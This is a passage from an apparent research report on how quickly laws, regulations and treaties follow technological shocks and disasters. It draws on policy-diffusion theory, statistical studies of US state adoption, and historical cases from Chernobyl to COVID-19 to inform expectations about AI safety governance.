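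The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, lists several reasons from Kingdon's work why policy windows close: the problem seems to have been fixed, people decide that nothing will come of the effort, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal wins out. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that a window may close before a workable solution has enough evidence behind it. This is especially difficult for AI, because there is little time after a new capability appears to find out which safeguards work on it.

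Suppose that attention lasts nine months after a capability shift, that drafting a law takes eight months, and that passing it takes six. A government that already has a draft can pass its law in six months. One that starts from nothing needs fourteen, so its bill is still in committee when attention fades, and it may wait years for another chance. Kingdon's theory therefore suggests that response times should fall into two groups, with some governments acting within months and others much later or never, so an average response time would describe neither group.

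The same reasoning applies to treaties. The newsletter theoptionspace compared historical disasters and concluded that warning shots tend to produce international agreements only where institutions, solutions and political support are already in place. After Chernobyl, for instance, states agreed on two conventions within five months through an existing nuclear agency. But the newsletter chose its cases partly because they come up often in writing on AI governance, so they can't show how often a warning shot leads to a treaty.

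DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles applying Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022. They also report a long-standing complaint that researchers use his terms without agreeing on what they mean. Every law has a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics behind it, so finding them after a law has passed is not a fair test of the theory. For a fair test, researchers would have to record which governments had drafts ready before the next capability shift. It would count against the theory if governments without drafts then acted just as quickly, or if major laws kept passing while nobody was paying attention.

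### Long stability and sudden bursts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied decades of policy and found long periods of near-stability broken by bursts of change. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. During the stable periods, a small group of officials and interested companies runs an area of policy. The group presents the subject as technical, or as a problem largely solved, and outsiders leave it alone. Politicians can attend to only a few issues at once, so pressure for change may build up without a response.

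A burst begins when people start to see the subject differently. Many Americans, for example, first expected cheap energy from nuclear power and later came to see it as a danger. New groups take an interest and bring the issue to committees, courts or states where the group that had controlled the policy has less power, and each success attracts more attention. Once attention moves elsewhere, a new group runs the policy under the new rules. Baumgartner, Jones and other researchers later found a similar pattern in public budgets, where most yearly changes are tiny and very large ones are more common than they would be under a bell curve.

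When institutions change in bursts, their recent pace of change is a poor guide to the future. If a country passes one AI safety measure in an ordinary year and fifteen in a burst year, with a 10% chance of a burst in any year, its long-run average is 2.4 measures a year, or 12 over five years. A forecaster who extrapolates from a burst year will expect 75, and one who extrapolates from an ordinary year will expect 5. The lower forecast has a 59% chance of being exactly right, which is the chance of five years without a burst, and is otherwise far too low. A forecaster would do better to give the chance of a burst and its likely size separately than to give a single number.

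A capability shift may start a burst of institutional change, but the theory does not predict which shifts will. A similar shift a year earlier might have led to nothing because politicians were busy with a war or a recession. Steady change in proportion to the problem would be evidence against the theory, for example if governments added a little regulation each time models improved a little. A few quiet years followed by a busy one would not confirm the theory, since that pattern often occurs by chance.

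### Four channels of diffusion

A burst of institutional change in one country may spread to others. Political scientists commonly distinguish four ways in which one government's adoption of a policy affects whether another adopts it, and each can work for or against safety rules.

| Channel | Why the second government responds | Speeds safety rules when | Slows them when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | It sees how the rule worked elsewhere | Early rules give quick, visible results | Governments wait for results, or the first rule goes badly |
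| Competition | It fears losing business or an advantage | Companies need access to a large market with strict rules | Countries attract developers with lax rules |
| Coercion | A stronger state or organisation applies pressure | The stronger party wants the rule | The stronger party opposes it |
| Emulation | It wants to resemble states it respects | Respected states adopt | Respected states hold back or repeal |

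Without outside pressure, emulation should be the fastest channel, because a government can copy another's law the week it passes. But the copied rules are likely to have no inspectors to enforce them. Learning takes longer because a law has to operate for some time before anyone can judge it, especially if it is meant to prevent rare catastrophes. Coercion can be quick when a government depends on the stronger party for trade or loans, but that government may drop the rule once the pressure ends.

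The effect of competition is the hardest to predict for AI. A developer that sells everywhere may find it cheaper to meet the strictest large market's standard in all its products, and may want other governments to impose that standard on its rivals. But if a rule covers training models rather than selling them, the developer can avoid it by training abroad. Governments that fear such a move, or fear falling behind a military rival, may delay their own rules until others act.

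Timing can help tell the channels apart, since governments that copy a law before it takes effect can't be learning from its results. Competition is a better explanation than emulation if a rule spreads mainly among trading rivals, but a worse one if it spreads among countries that admire the first adopter and hardly trade with it. In practice, though, the same countries often trade with, admire and talk to each other. Petrova's explanation of the weapons bans doesn't fit neatly into any of the four channels, because the early supporters wanted to lead and so had no earlier adopters to copy.

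### Why rules may lag behind technology

All of these theories allow for a fast response under the right conditions, but legal scholars who write about the "pacing problem" expect the law to fall behind routinely. Technology can change with each new product, while making a law takes about as long as ever. If a law takes 30 months to make and a new generation of models appears every ten months, the law arrives three generations late. If generations start to appear every five months, the same 30-month process produces a law that is six generations late.

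David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that starting earlier may not help. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change, so a government that acts early risks regulating the wrong thing. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct later.

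The second half of this dilemma applies to some AI models more than others. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in an afternoon, which is much easier than rebuilding a road network. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, others may have copied them, and the company can't take those copies back. The case for early rules is therefore stronger for openly published models, though it is equally hard to know what to require for both kinds.

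Critics of the pacing argument reply that it covers only new statutes. Soft law, meaning standards, guidelines and codes of conduct without direct legal force, can appear within weeks and change as the technology does. But companies can ignore it when compliance becomes costly, unless customers, insurers or courts start to rely on it.

Existing laws also apply to new technology, so the lag may be close to zero. Fraud laws still apply when a chatbot commits the fraud on someone's behalf, and a regulator with powers over unsafe products needs no new law to investigate an AI toy. But most of these laws take effect after an injury, and the case may take years. They rarely require developers to test models for dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, as many proposed AI safety rules would.

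A legislature can also write rules in advance. It might require extra safeguards for any model that passes a stated test of dangerous capability, or let an agency update the test without a new vote. The requirement then applies as soon as the capability appears, because the rule has already been drafted. This works only if the drafters predicted the right capability. A threshold based on the computing power used in training, for example, would miss a dangerous model trained with less.

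These replies make the pacing problem easier to test. If the problem is general to law, binding rules should keep arriving after the capabilities they address, and the delay, measured in model generations, should grow. Enforced rules that regularly applied on the day a capability appeared would be evidence against it. So would a delay that stayed at two generations while development sped up, since institutions would have sped up too.

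## Statistical studies of how laws and treaties spread

Since the 1960s, political scientists have collected the dates of thousands of laws. Most come from the American states, where fifty legislatures with similar powers deal with many of the same problems. The models can be compared with how long these laws took to spread. Some reached half of the states in less than two years, while others took more than fifteen.

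### Pioneers and laggards

For *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, Walker (1969) gathered the dates on which 48 states adopted 88 policies, from highway departments to civil rights laws. He scored each state by how early it usually acted. If a policy took 20 years to spread from the first adopter to the last, a state that adopted it after ten years scored halfway between them. New York was the fastest state on average and Mississippi the slowest, although Mississippi was the first to adopt a general sales tax.

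Policies took an average of 52.3 years to spread from the first state to the last in 1870–1899 and 25.6 years in 1930–1966. The first twenty adoptions sped up much less, from an average of 22.9 years to 18.4. Walker attributes the larger change among slow states partly to federal grants and partly to associations that kept state officials in touch with each other. Censoring also explains some of it, because the newer policies had not yet reached the slowest states, so their measured spread times were too short.

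Twenty of 48 states is 42%, so even in the most recent period it took more than 18 years on average after the first adoption for half the states to adopt.

Walker counted all adoptions equally, regardless of their results. For example, Oklahoma counts as having a civil rights commission, although its legislature gave the new commission only $2,500.

### Why some laws spread faster

Policies vary widely around the 18-year average. Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, fitted the Bass model to 81 state policies to estimate how much outside influence and imitation contributed to the spread of each. The table shows four policies that illustrate the range, and its last column is derived from the fitted curves.

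| Policy | Period | Outside influence (p) | Imitation (q) | Years to reach 25 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory motorcycle helmets | 1967–1985 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| Charter schools | 1991–2004 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 6.5 |
| Restaurant smoking bans | 1981–2000 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 17 |
| Amber Alerts | 1999–2006 | 0.00 | 3.01 | – |

The Amber Alert, a public bulletin about an abducted child, has no figure in the last column because a Bass curve without outside influence never starts. Once a few states had the system, the others copied it at about three times the average rate for the 81 policies. It was simple and popular, and hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it. Smoking bans spread slowly against organised opposition, and the estimates for them are less certain.

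Helmet laws spread fast because the federal government tied highway money to them. Congress removed the penalty in 1976, and by 1980 about half of the states had repealed or weakened their laws, as one would expect if they had been coerced into passing them.

Boushey found similar differences between groups of policies. Imitation averaged 1.28 for eight child welfare policies and 0.27 for five policies on professional licensing. The groups are small, and the differences between areas were not statistically significant by the usual standard. But the pattern agrees with a 2009 study by Sean Nicholson-Crotty, who found that laws spread faster if the public cares about the issue and the policy is simple. Later work with a finer measure of speed confirmed this, and also found that federal incentives speed up adoption.

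On this evidence, a ban on AI-generated sexual images of children should spread much faster than a requirement to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The testing requirement is technical, few voters have a view on it, and it affects a wealthy industry.

### Faster and more partisan

Walker's data ended in the 1960s. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) updated his scores, and Boehmke and other researchers have since built a public database of more than 700 policies. With longer records, researchers can ask whether states still follow the same neighbours.

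DellaVigna and Kim (2022), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, found that over the previous two decades states tended to adopt policies already adopted by other states under the same party's control, even after allowing for voters' political preferences. The later version of the paper covers seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, a state was most likely to follow nearby states and those whose voters had similar preferences. Since 2000, party alignment has been the strongest predictor, and adoption has become faster.

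Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is an example of the change. When states began introducing it in 1966, their decisions were almost unrelated to how they voted. Its expansion under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 spread mainly among Democratic states, although a larger share of people in Republican states stood to benefit.

Explanations other than polarisation are possible, according to an account of the research in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics. But whatever the reason, a law that appeals to one party can now spread quickly through the states that party controls and then stop. A forecaster who sees fifteen states adopt an AI law in two years should check which party governs them before assuming that the next ten will follow.

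### Data-breach notification

Data-breach notification laws require organisations to tell people when someone has obtained their personal data without permission. In April 2002, intruders accessed payroll data on about 265,000 California state employees. California enacted the first such law that September, and it took effect in July 2003. No other state passed one for more than two years after California did.

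In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal data, wrote to tell about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained their records. Only California required such letters, and officials elsewhere demanded to know whether their own residents were affected. The company soon wrote to about 110,000 more people. The table shows how many states enacted notification laws covering businesses.

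| Year | States without a law at the start | States that enacted one | Hazard rate per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | 49 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 2005 | 49 | 21 | 43% | 22 |
| 2006 | 28 | 12 | 43% | 34 |
| 2007 | 16 | 4 | 25% | 38 |
| 2008 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 44 |
| 2009 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 45 |
| 2010 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 46 |
| 2011–2018 | 4 | 4 | 15% | 50 |

Arkansas was the first state to pass a law after ChoicePoint's disclosure, at the end of March 2005, which gives a first-response time of about six weeks. The 25th state passed its law during 2006, so half-adoption took between 11 and 22 months from the disclosure, or between 40 and 51 months from California's law. The last two states, South Dakota and Alabama, passed their laws in March 2018, thirteen years after the disclosure.

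Other states could have copied California's law earlier, but they wanted it only after an alarming event. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The timing also helped, because the news came in February of an odd-numbered year, when nearly every state legislature was in session. Arkansas, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, whose legislatures then held regular sessions only in odd years, all passed laws in 2005. If the letters had gone out that August, those five states might have waited until 2007.

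ChoicePoint was only one cause of the surge. Bank of America, LexisNexis and the payment processor CardSystems also disclosed large losses of data within the next four months. The first law helped create demand for the others, since without it ChoicePoint might never have disclosed its breach. A rule that makes AI developers report incidents could likewise reveal to other governments a danger they had not known about.

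The breach notification laws varied in strength. Georgia's initially covered data brokers but not most other businesses. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average.

### Election monitoring

Governments have also adopted practices quickly after a long delay. International election monitors watch a country's elections and report on whether they are fair, normally at the government's invitation. Kelley's *Assessing the Complex Evolution of Norms* covers 177 countries and 18 monitoring organisations, focusing on countries that were not established democracies. Until 1987, monitors attended fewer than 10% of these countries' elections on average. The share rose to 28% in 1989, 44% in 1990, nearly 70% by 1998 and 81.5% in 2004.

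The Organization of American States began observing elections in sovereign countries in 1962, and it took 28 years for the share of elections monitored to pass a third. The share passed half between 1990 and 1998. Kelley regards this as a norm cascade with a tipping point around 1990, when the share was close to the level at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect one. But monitoring spread fastest between 1988 and 1990, as the share approached and crossed a third, and more slowly afterwards. The end of the Cold War may explain the timing better than any fixed threshold. Governments that could no longer count on a superpower's support needed new allies and money, and Western countries increasingly wanted to see clean elections first.

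Kelley also explains why governments that intended to cheat invited election monitors. Honest governments had little to lose from inviting them, so once many had done so, refusing looked like an admission of cheating. A cheating government therefore let monitors in because it might still escape detection, whereas refusing was sure to attract criticism. To test this explanation, Kelley listed what one should observe if it were right and rated how easily something else could account for each observation. Cheating in front of invited monitors was among the strongest evidence, because a government that sincerely believed in fair elections would not do it.

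AI companies could come under similar pressure. If most of them let outside evaluators examine their models, a company that refused would seem to have something to hide. But agreeing to an evaluation would not necessarily mean that a company was safe.

### How long treaties and regulations take

A government can invite monitors by letter, but a treaty takes effect only after states agree on a text and enough of them ratify it. Nine well-known treaties show how long this can take, counting from the first formal negotiating session or, for the mine ban, from the Ottawa conference.

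| Treaty | Talks began | Text adopted | In force | Years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.1 |
| Mine ban | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 2.4 |
| UN climate convention | February 1991 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 3.1 |
| Tobacco control convention | October 2000 | May 2003 | February 2005 | 4.3 |
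| Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants | June 1998 | May 2001 | May 2004 | 5.9 |
| Minamata Convention on mercury | June 2010 | October 2013 | August 2017 | 7.2 |
| High seas treaty | September 2018 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 7.3 |
| Law of the sea convention | December 1973 | April 1982 | November 1994 | 20.9 |
| Nuclear test ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Over 32 |

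The median is 5.9 years. This is probably too low for most treaties, because the sample is not random and the figure leaves out preliminary talks, which can last for years, and negotiations that never produced a text.

In six of the eight treaties that came into force, governments spent longer ratifying the text than negotiating it. How soon a treaty takes effect also depends on how many states must ratify it and which ones. The nuclear test ban needs ratification by 44 named countries, so any one of them can hold it up. The same would be true of a treaty on advanced AI that needed ratification by every country with a leading developer.

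National regulations can take as long as treaties. In the United States, Congress often passes a law in general terms and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that 16 major rules had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012 it found that 58 workplace safety standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average, and the slowest had taken nineteen. If an AI law leaves an agency to define dangerous capabilities, it could pass within months of a sudden capability gain and still lack that definition several model generations later.

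### Statistical work on AI rules

Research on AI legislation is at an early stage. The number of US state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, but one state can pass several, so the total does not show how many states have acted. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counted 31 states that had set up a committee to study AI, 18 of which had published a report. It also cites Parinandi and colleagues, who found that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped these laws pass, or legislatures that already wanted to regulate AI may have been more likely to set one up.

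Guidance to schools is better documented. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collects the documents that state education departments have published on using AI in schools. Oregon published the first in August 2023, about nine months after the release of ChatGPT. By the end of August 2026, 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued guidance. The 25th state therefore acted within 45 months of ChatGPT's release, but the exact half-adoption time is hard to establish because many documents give only the date of their latest revision, or no date at all. Even the upper limit of 45 months is short by Walker's standards, as one might expect of non-binding advice that needs no vote.

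Memon and colleagues then looked for signs that the departments had learned from each other. They found 61 citations of other states, mostly of early publishers such as Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. Of these, 53 only referred readers to the other state's work, while eight took something specific, such as a model or a piece of text. California published second but was cited by only four states, so publishing early was not enough to be widely cited.

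TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that offers model guidance, had a stronger influence. The documents of 28 jurisdictions cite it. Wyoming used its template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. If researchers had compared only the states' texts, they might have concluded that Utah copied Wyoming.

Walker reports a similar case from the 1930s, when twenty states closely copied California's fair trade law and ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors. Shared mistakes are unusually good evidence of copying, because states responding separately to a common problem are unlikely to make the same ones. After someone noticed the errors, seventeen states instead copied Arkansas's version, which reproduced a model written by a trade association, the National Association of Retail Druggists.

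Party seems to matter less in the school guidance than in DellaVigna and Kim's data. Memon and colleagues found no significant relation between a legislature's party balance and the topics a document covers. But they compared only jurisdictions that had issued guidance, so they could not tell whether party affected which states issued it. With 36 documents, they could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

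In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared governments' public registers of the AI systems they use, examining 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They checked which of 23 kinds of information each register asks for, then scored how much any two registers have in common. A score of 1 would mean that both ask for exactly the same kinds of information.

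If governments copied the latest registers, those created around the same time should be more alike. Pairs created within two years of each other had an average similarity score of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for other pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Das and Guha conclude that the idea of a register can spread without its design. They add that similarity alone can't establish borrowing, because governments with the same administrative task may choose the same categories independently. Every register names the system and the organisation responsible for it, for instance, which governments could easily decide to do without copying each other, but only the American one includes a question about how a person can appeal.

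Similar gaps appear in state policy. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 AI governance documents from 19 states and studied North Carolina in detail. North Carolina's framework tells state agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but also says that it creates no enforceable right. A dataset of adoptions would count the state as having a notice rule, even though a resident who received no notice could not use the framework to demand one.

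### Laws that never spread

Most of these datasets leave out policies that failed to spread. Walker included only policies enacted by at least twenty states, and Boushey only those enacted by at least ten. A practical reason is that a law in force has a date and a statute number, while a proposal that died in committee may have left little trace. The resulting figures describe how fast a policy spreads if it spreads widely.

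In a hypothetical example, one proposed law in ten eventually reaches half of the states, and those that do take a median of four years. A new AI rule would then have a one in twenty chance of reaching half of the states within four years, but a forecaster who looked only at the successful laws would put the chance at one in two.

Most of the policies also spread without a sudden event prompting them. States created highway departments and arts councils as traffic and wealth grew over decades, so their average pace is a poor guide to how fast AI policies would spread in the months after a sudden capability gain. Data breach notification laws are a closer parallel, but this is a single case that researchers remember partly because so many states acted.

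A larger shock does not guarantee a larger response. In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach affecting about 147 million Americans, roughly a thousand times as many people as ChoicePoint's. Within seven months, South Dakota and Alabama, the only states still without a breach notification law, each passed one. Congress had considered a national law for more than a decade but still did not pass one. A list of enacted laws would include the two state laws but not Congress's failure to act.

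## Historical cases of response to accidents and discovered harms

The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 both have the highest severity rating on the international scale. Governments adopted two binding conventions within five months of Chernobyl, but agreed only on a voluntary plan after Fukushima. These accidents, like the data breaches at ChoicePoint and Equifax, show that the scale of the harm is a poor predictor of how fast the law changes.

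The table compares ten starting points for nine accidents and harms. The lag is the time from the trigger to the adoption of the first new binding rule. That rule is national for the drug disasters and Three Mile Island, and international for the rest.

| Trigger | First binding response | Lag | What already existed | What did not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | US drug safety law, June 1938 | 8 months | A food and drug bill, stuck since 1933 | A duty to prove that drugs work |
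| Thalidomide withdrawal, November 1961 | US drug amendments, October 1962 | 10 months | A drug regulator and a bill on drug prices | The price measures in that bill |
| Ozone hypothesis, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | No ozone treaty | Early international limits |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | A framework treaty | An immediate phase-out |
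| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | US emergency planning rule, August 1980 | 17 months | A national regulator | A treaty |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | An international agency and written guidelines | Binding safety standards |
| SARS, March 2003 | Revised health regulations, May 2005 | 26 months | A revision under way since 1995 | Power to enforce them |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | No new worldwide treaty | – | An agency and several conventions | A duty to upgrade old reactors |
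| Ebola, March 2014 | No new treaty | – | The 2005 health regulations | Binding changes to them |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Amended health regulations, June 2024 | 52 months | The 2005 health regulations | A pandemic treaty in force |

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The commission, which regulates American reactors, ordered changes at plants of the same design within weeks and issued a general rule on emergency planning in August 1980. By then the companies that ran the reactors had set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

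The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO's chairman, William Lee, described its origins at a public meeting in March 1980, transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). He said that by April and May 1979, many people in the industry could see that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. According to Lee, they had assumed that a plant was safe if it complied with the regulations, and they learned from the accident that this was wrong.

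INPO was still small when Lee spoke, with a budget of $11 million for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from the companies it was going to inspect. It had formed two evaluation teams, and its president called their first visits pilots because the teams were developing their methods.

Lee said the companies now understood how much they depended on each other, presumably because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. They also planned to have INPO certify which companies qualified for insurance against the cost of buying replacement electricity after an accident, so ignoring its inspectors could be expensive. AI developers would have a similar reason to inspect each other if an accident at one company damaged the business of the rest, but not if customers moved to a rival.

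No treaty followed the Three Mile Island accident. Little radioactivity had escaped, and the United States could correct the faults that investigators found without other countries' help. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began offering inspections to countries that asked for them, but in 1986 it was still carrying out only about three a year.

INPO had more influence abroad after Chernobyl. Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in May 1989, three years after the accident, and modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. WANO now has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors, by its own count.

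INPO membership is still voluntary. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, but that several startups that want to build new reactors are reluctant to join. A norm that every company has adopted can therefore weaken as new companies enter the industry, even if no existing company abandons it. This could happen faster in AI, where companies are easier to start.

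### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident. The IAEA's board then called a meeting of government experts to draft two conventions, one on early warning and one on emergency assistance. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* reports that experts from 62 countries finished both drafts within five weeks, by mid-August. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September. The early-warning convention came into force a month later and the assistance convention in February 1987.

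The experts could work from earlier IAEA texts. The agency had circulated model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967 and published guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Soviet officials had helped write the reporting guidelines. The Soviet Union and the Western countries were already IAEA members, so they did not have to agree on a host for the talks during the Cold War.

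The conventions also required little. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that a country had to give warning only if contamination was likely to cross a border and to matter for another country's safety. The head of the Soviet delegation said his government had been slow because it had not realised how far the contamination would spread. Under the new convention, a government that made the same mistake could still delay.

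Several countries wanted to cover smaller accidents as well, but the conference referred their proposals to the IAEA's board. It also left binding safety standards and compensation for later. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, called the result the common denominator that governments could achieve that day. He defended it by saying that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

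The same agency took longer over an earlier convention, when there was no disaster to respond to. In 1975 governments took up the idea of a treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft. They adopted it in 1979, and it came into force only in February 1987. But this treaty required more of its members, who had to guard shipments and prosecute thieves. It also needed 21 ratifications, while the early-warning convention needed the consent of only three states. So the accident was one of several reasons the later convention was faster.

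The early notification convention also spread quickly. Fifty countries signed it on the first day, and Watanabe's list from August 1987 has 68 signatories, at a time when the IAEA had about 113 members. If signing counts as adoption, the convention reached half-adoption less than 16 months after Chernobyl. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties today, including four international organisations. Rules for running reactors safely took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after the accident, and it relies mainly on members reviewing each other's reports.

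In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that September. This was almost as fast as the response to Chernobyl, but the plan was voluntary.

One explanation for the weaker response is that most of the harm stayed in Japan. Another is that the easier treaties already existed. Countries had agreed in 1986 to warn each other, but they still faced the harder question of whether to accept binding standards for their own reactors. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to require safety improvements at existing plants. In February 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration instead.

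Individual governments went further. Germany's parliament voted in June 2011 to close the country's reactors by the end of 2022. It could return to the approach of a 2002 phase-out law, which the government had relaxed in 2010. The European Union tightened its binding rules on reactor safety in 2014. A study that looked only for worldwide treaties would find no legal response to Fukushima.

### Ozone and the choice of starting date

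The first warning about the ozone layer came long before anyone observed serious damage. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases commonly used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to limit CFCs.

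| End point | Date | Years from the hypothesis | Years from the report of the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon bans CFC spray cans | June 1975 | 1.0 | Before it |
| US federal rules against most CFC sprays | March 1978 | 3.7 | Before it |
| Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs | March 1985 | 10.7 | Before it |
| Montreal Protocol adopted | September 1987 | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| Montreal Protocol in force | January 1989 | 14.5 | 3.6 |

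The response to the ozone problem took from one year to more than fourteen, depending on the dates chosen. For AI, 1974 is comparable to the publication of a paper that predicts a dangerous capability, and 1985 to an event that shows everyone the danger.

Counting from 1985 makes governments look faster than they were. They had spent years discussing ozone through the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and they had signed the Vienna Convention two months before the report appeared. The convention committed them to cooperate on research and gave them a treaty to which they could add limits. If the ozone hole had been discovered in 1975, there would have been no such treaty, and the response might have taken much longer than 28 months.

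### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

Preparation had a similar effect after SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread between countries in 2003. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert that March, and its members adopted revised International Health Regulations 26 months later, in May 2005. They had asked for a revision in 1995, ten years before they adopted it. The regulations oblige countries to report outbreaks that may threaten others, and they bind WHO's members without ratification unless a country objects within a set period.

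The West African Ebola epidemic, which WHO reported in March 2014, killed more than 11,000 people, compared with fewer than 800 for SARS. WHO did not declare an international emergency until August, which critics called far too late. It later set up an emergency fund and a new emergencies programme, but its members adopted no new binding rules.

COVID-19 caused far more harm in far more countries than either. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. In December 2021 its members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They amended the health regulations in June 2024 and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, 64 months after the declaration.

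The Pandemic Agreement is still not in force because WHO member states have not finished a central part of it, the annex on sharing dangerous pathogens. The annex is meant to set out how countries will share samples and genetic data, as well as the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement without it (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026).

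Countries disagree on what they should get in return for sharing pathogen data. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to pathogens' genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries would then share data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines that companies make from it. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake.

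Negotiators ended their ninth round on 13 November 2026 with progress but no final text. They plan three more rounds and hope to finish before WHO's annual assembly in May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). If they succeed, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after WHO declared the emergency, and it will then need 60 ratifications. As the November round began, WHO's director-general urged negotiators to finish, but they did not do so even with an Ebola epidemic in Congo (Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)).

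This agreement's adoption date is therefore misleading. After a disaster, governments may readily agree that they need a treaty but struggle to agree on who gives up what. They can show a result by adopting the general text and moving the dispute to an annex, much as legislatures leave the details of a law to an agency. An AI treaty could likewise leave the inspection of developers to an annex.

### Two drug disasters

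National legislatures can act without the consent of other countries, and two American drug laws passed within a year of the events that prompted them. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because its label called it an elixir, which meant it should have contained alcohol.

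President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight months after the FDA learned of the deaths. The act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress had been considering a broader food and drug bill since 1933 but added this requirement only after the disaster. A bill already under discussion can thus be useful even if it doesn't yet contain the right solution.

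Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children worldwide. The manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, warned of the link. Few children were affected in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, was not satisfied with the safety evidence and held up approval.

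Most Americans learned of this from a newspaper story about Kelsey in July 1962. President John F. Kennedy signed amendments to the drug law on 10 October, less than three months after the story and ten months after the withdrawal. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices. Congress dropped his main proposals on prices but kept a requirement that companies prove their drugs work. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Other parts of the law were more relevant to the disaster, such as the rule that the FDA had to actively approve a drug before it could go on sale.

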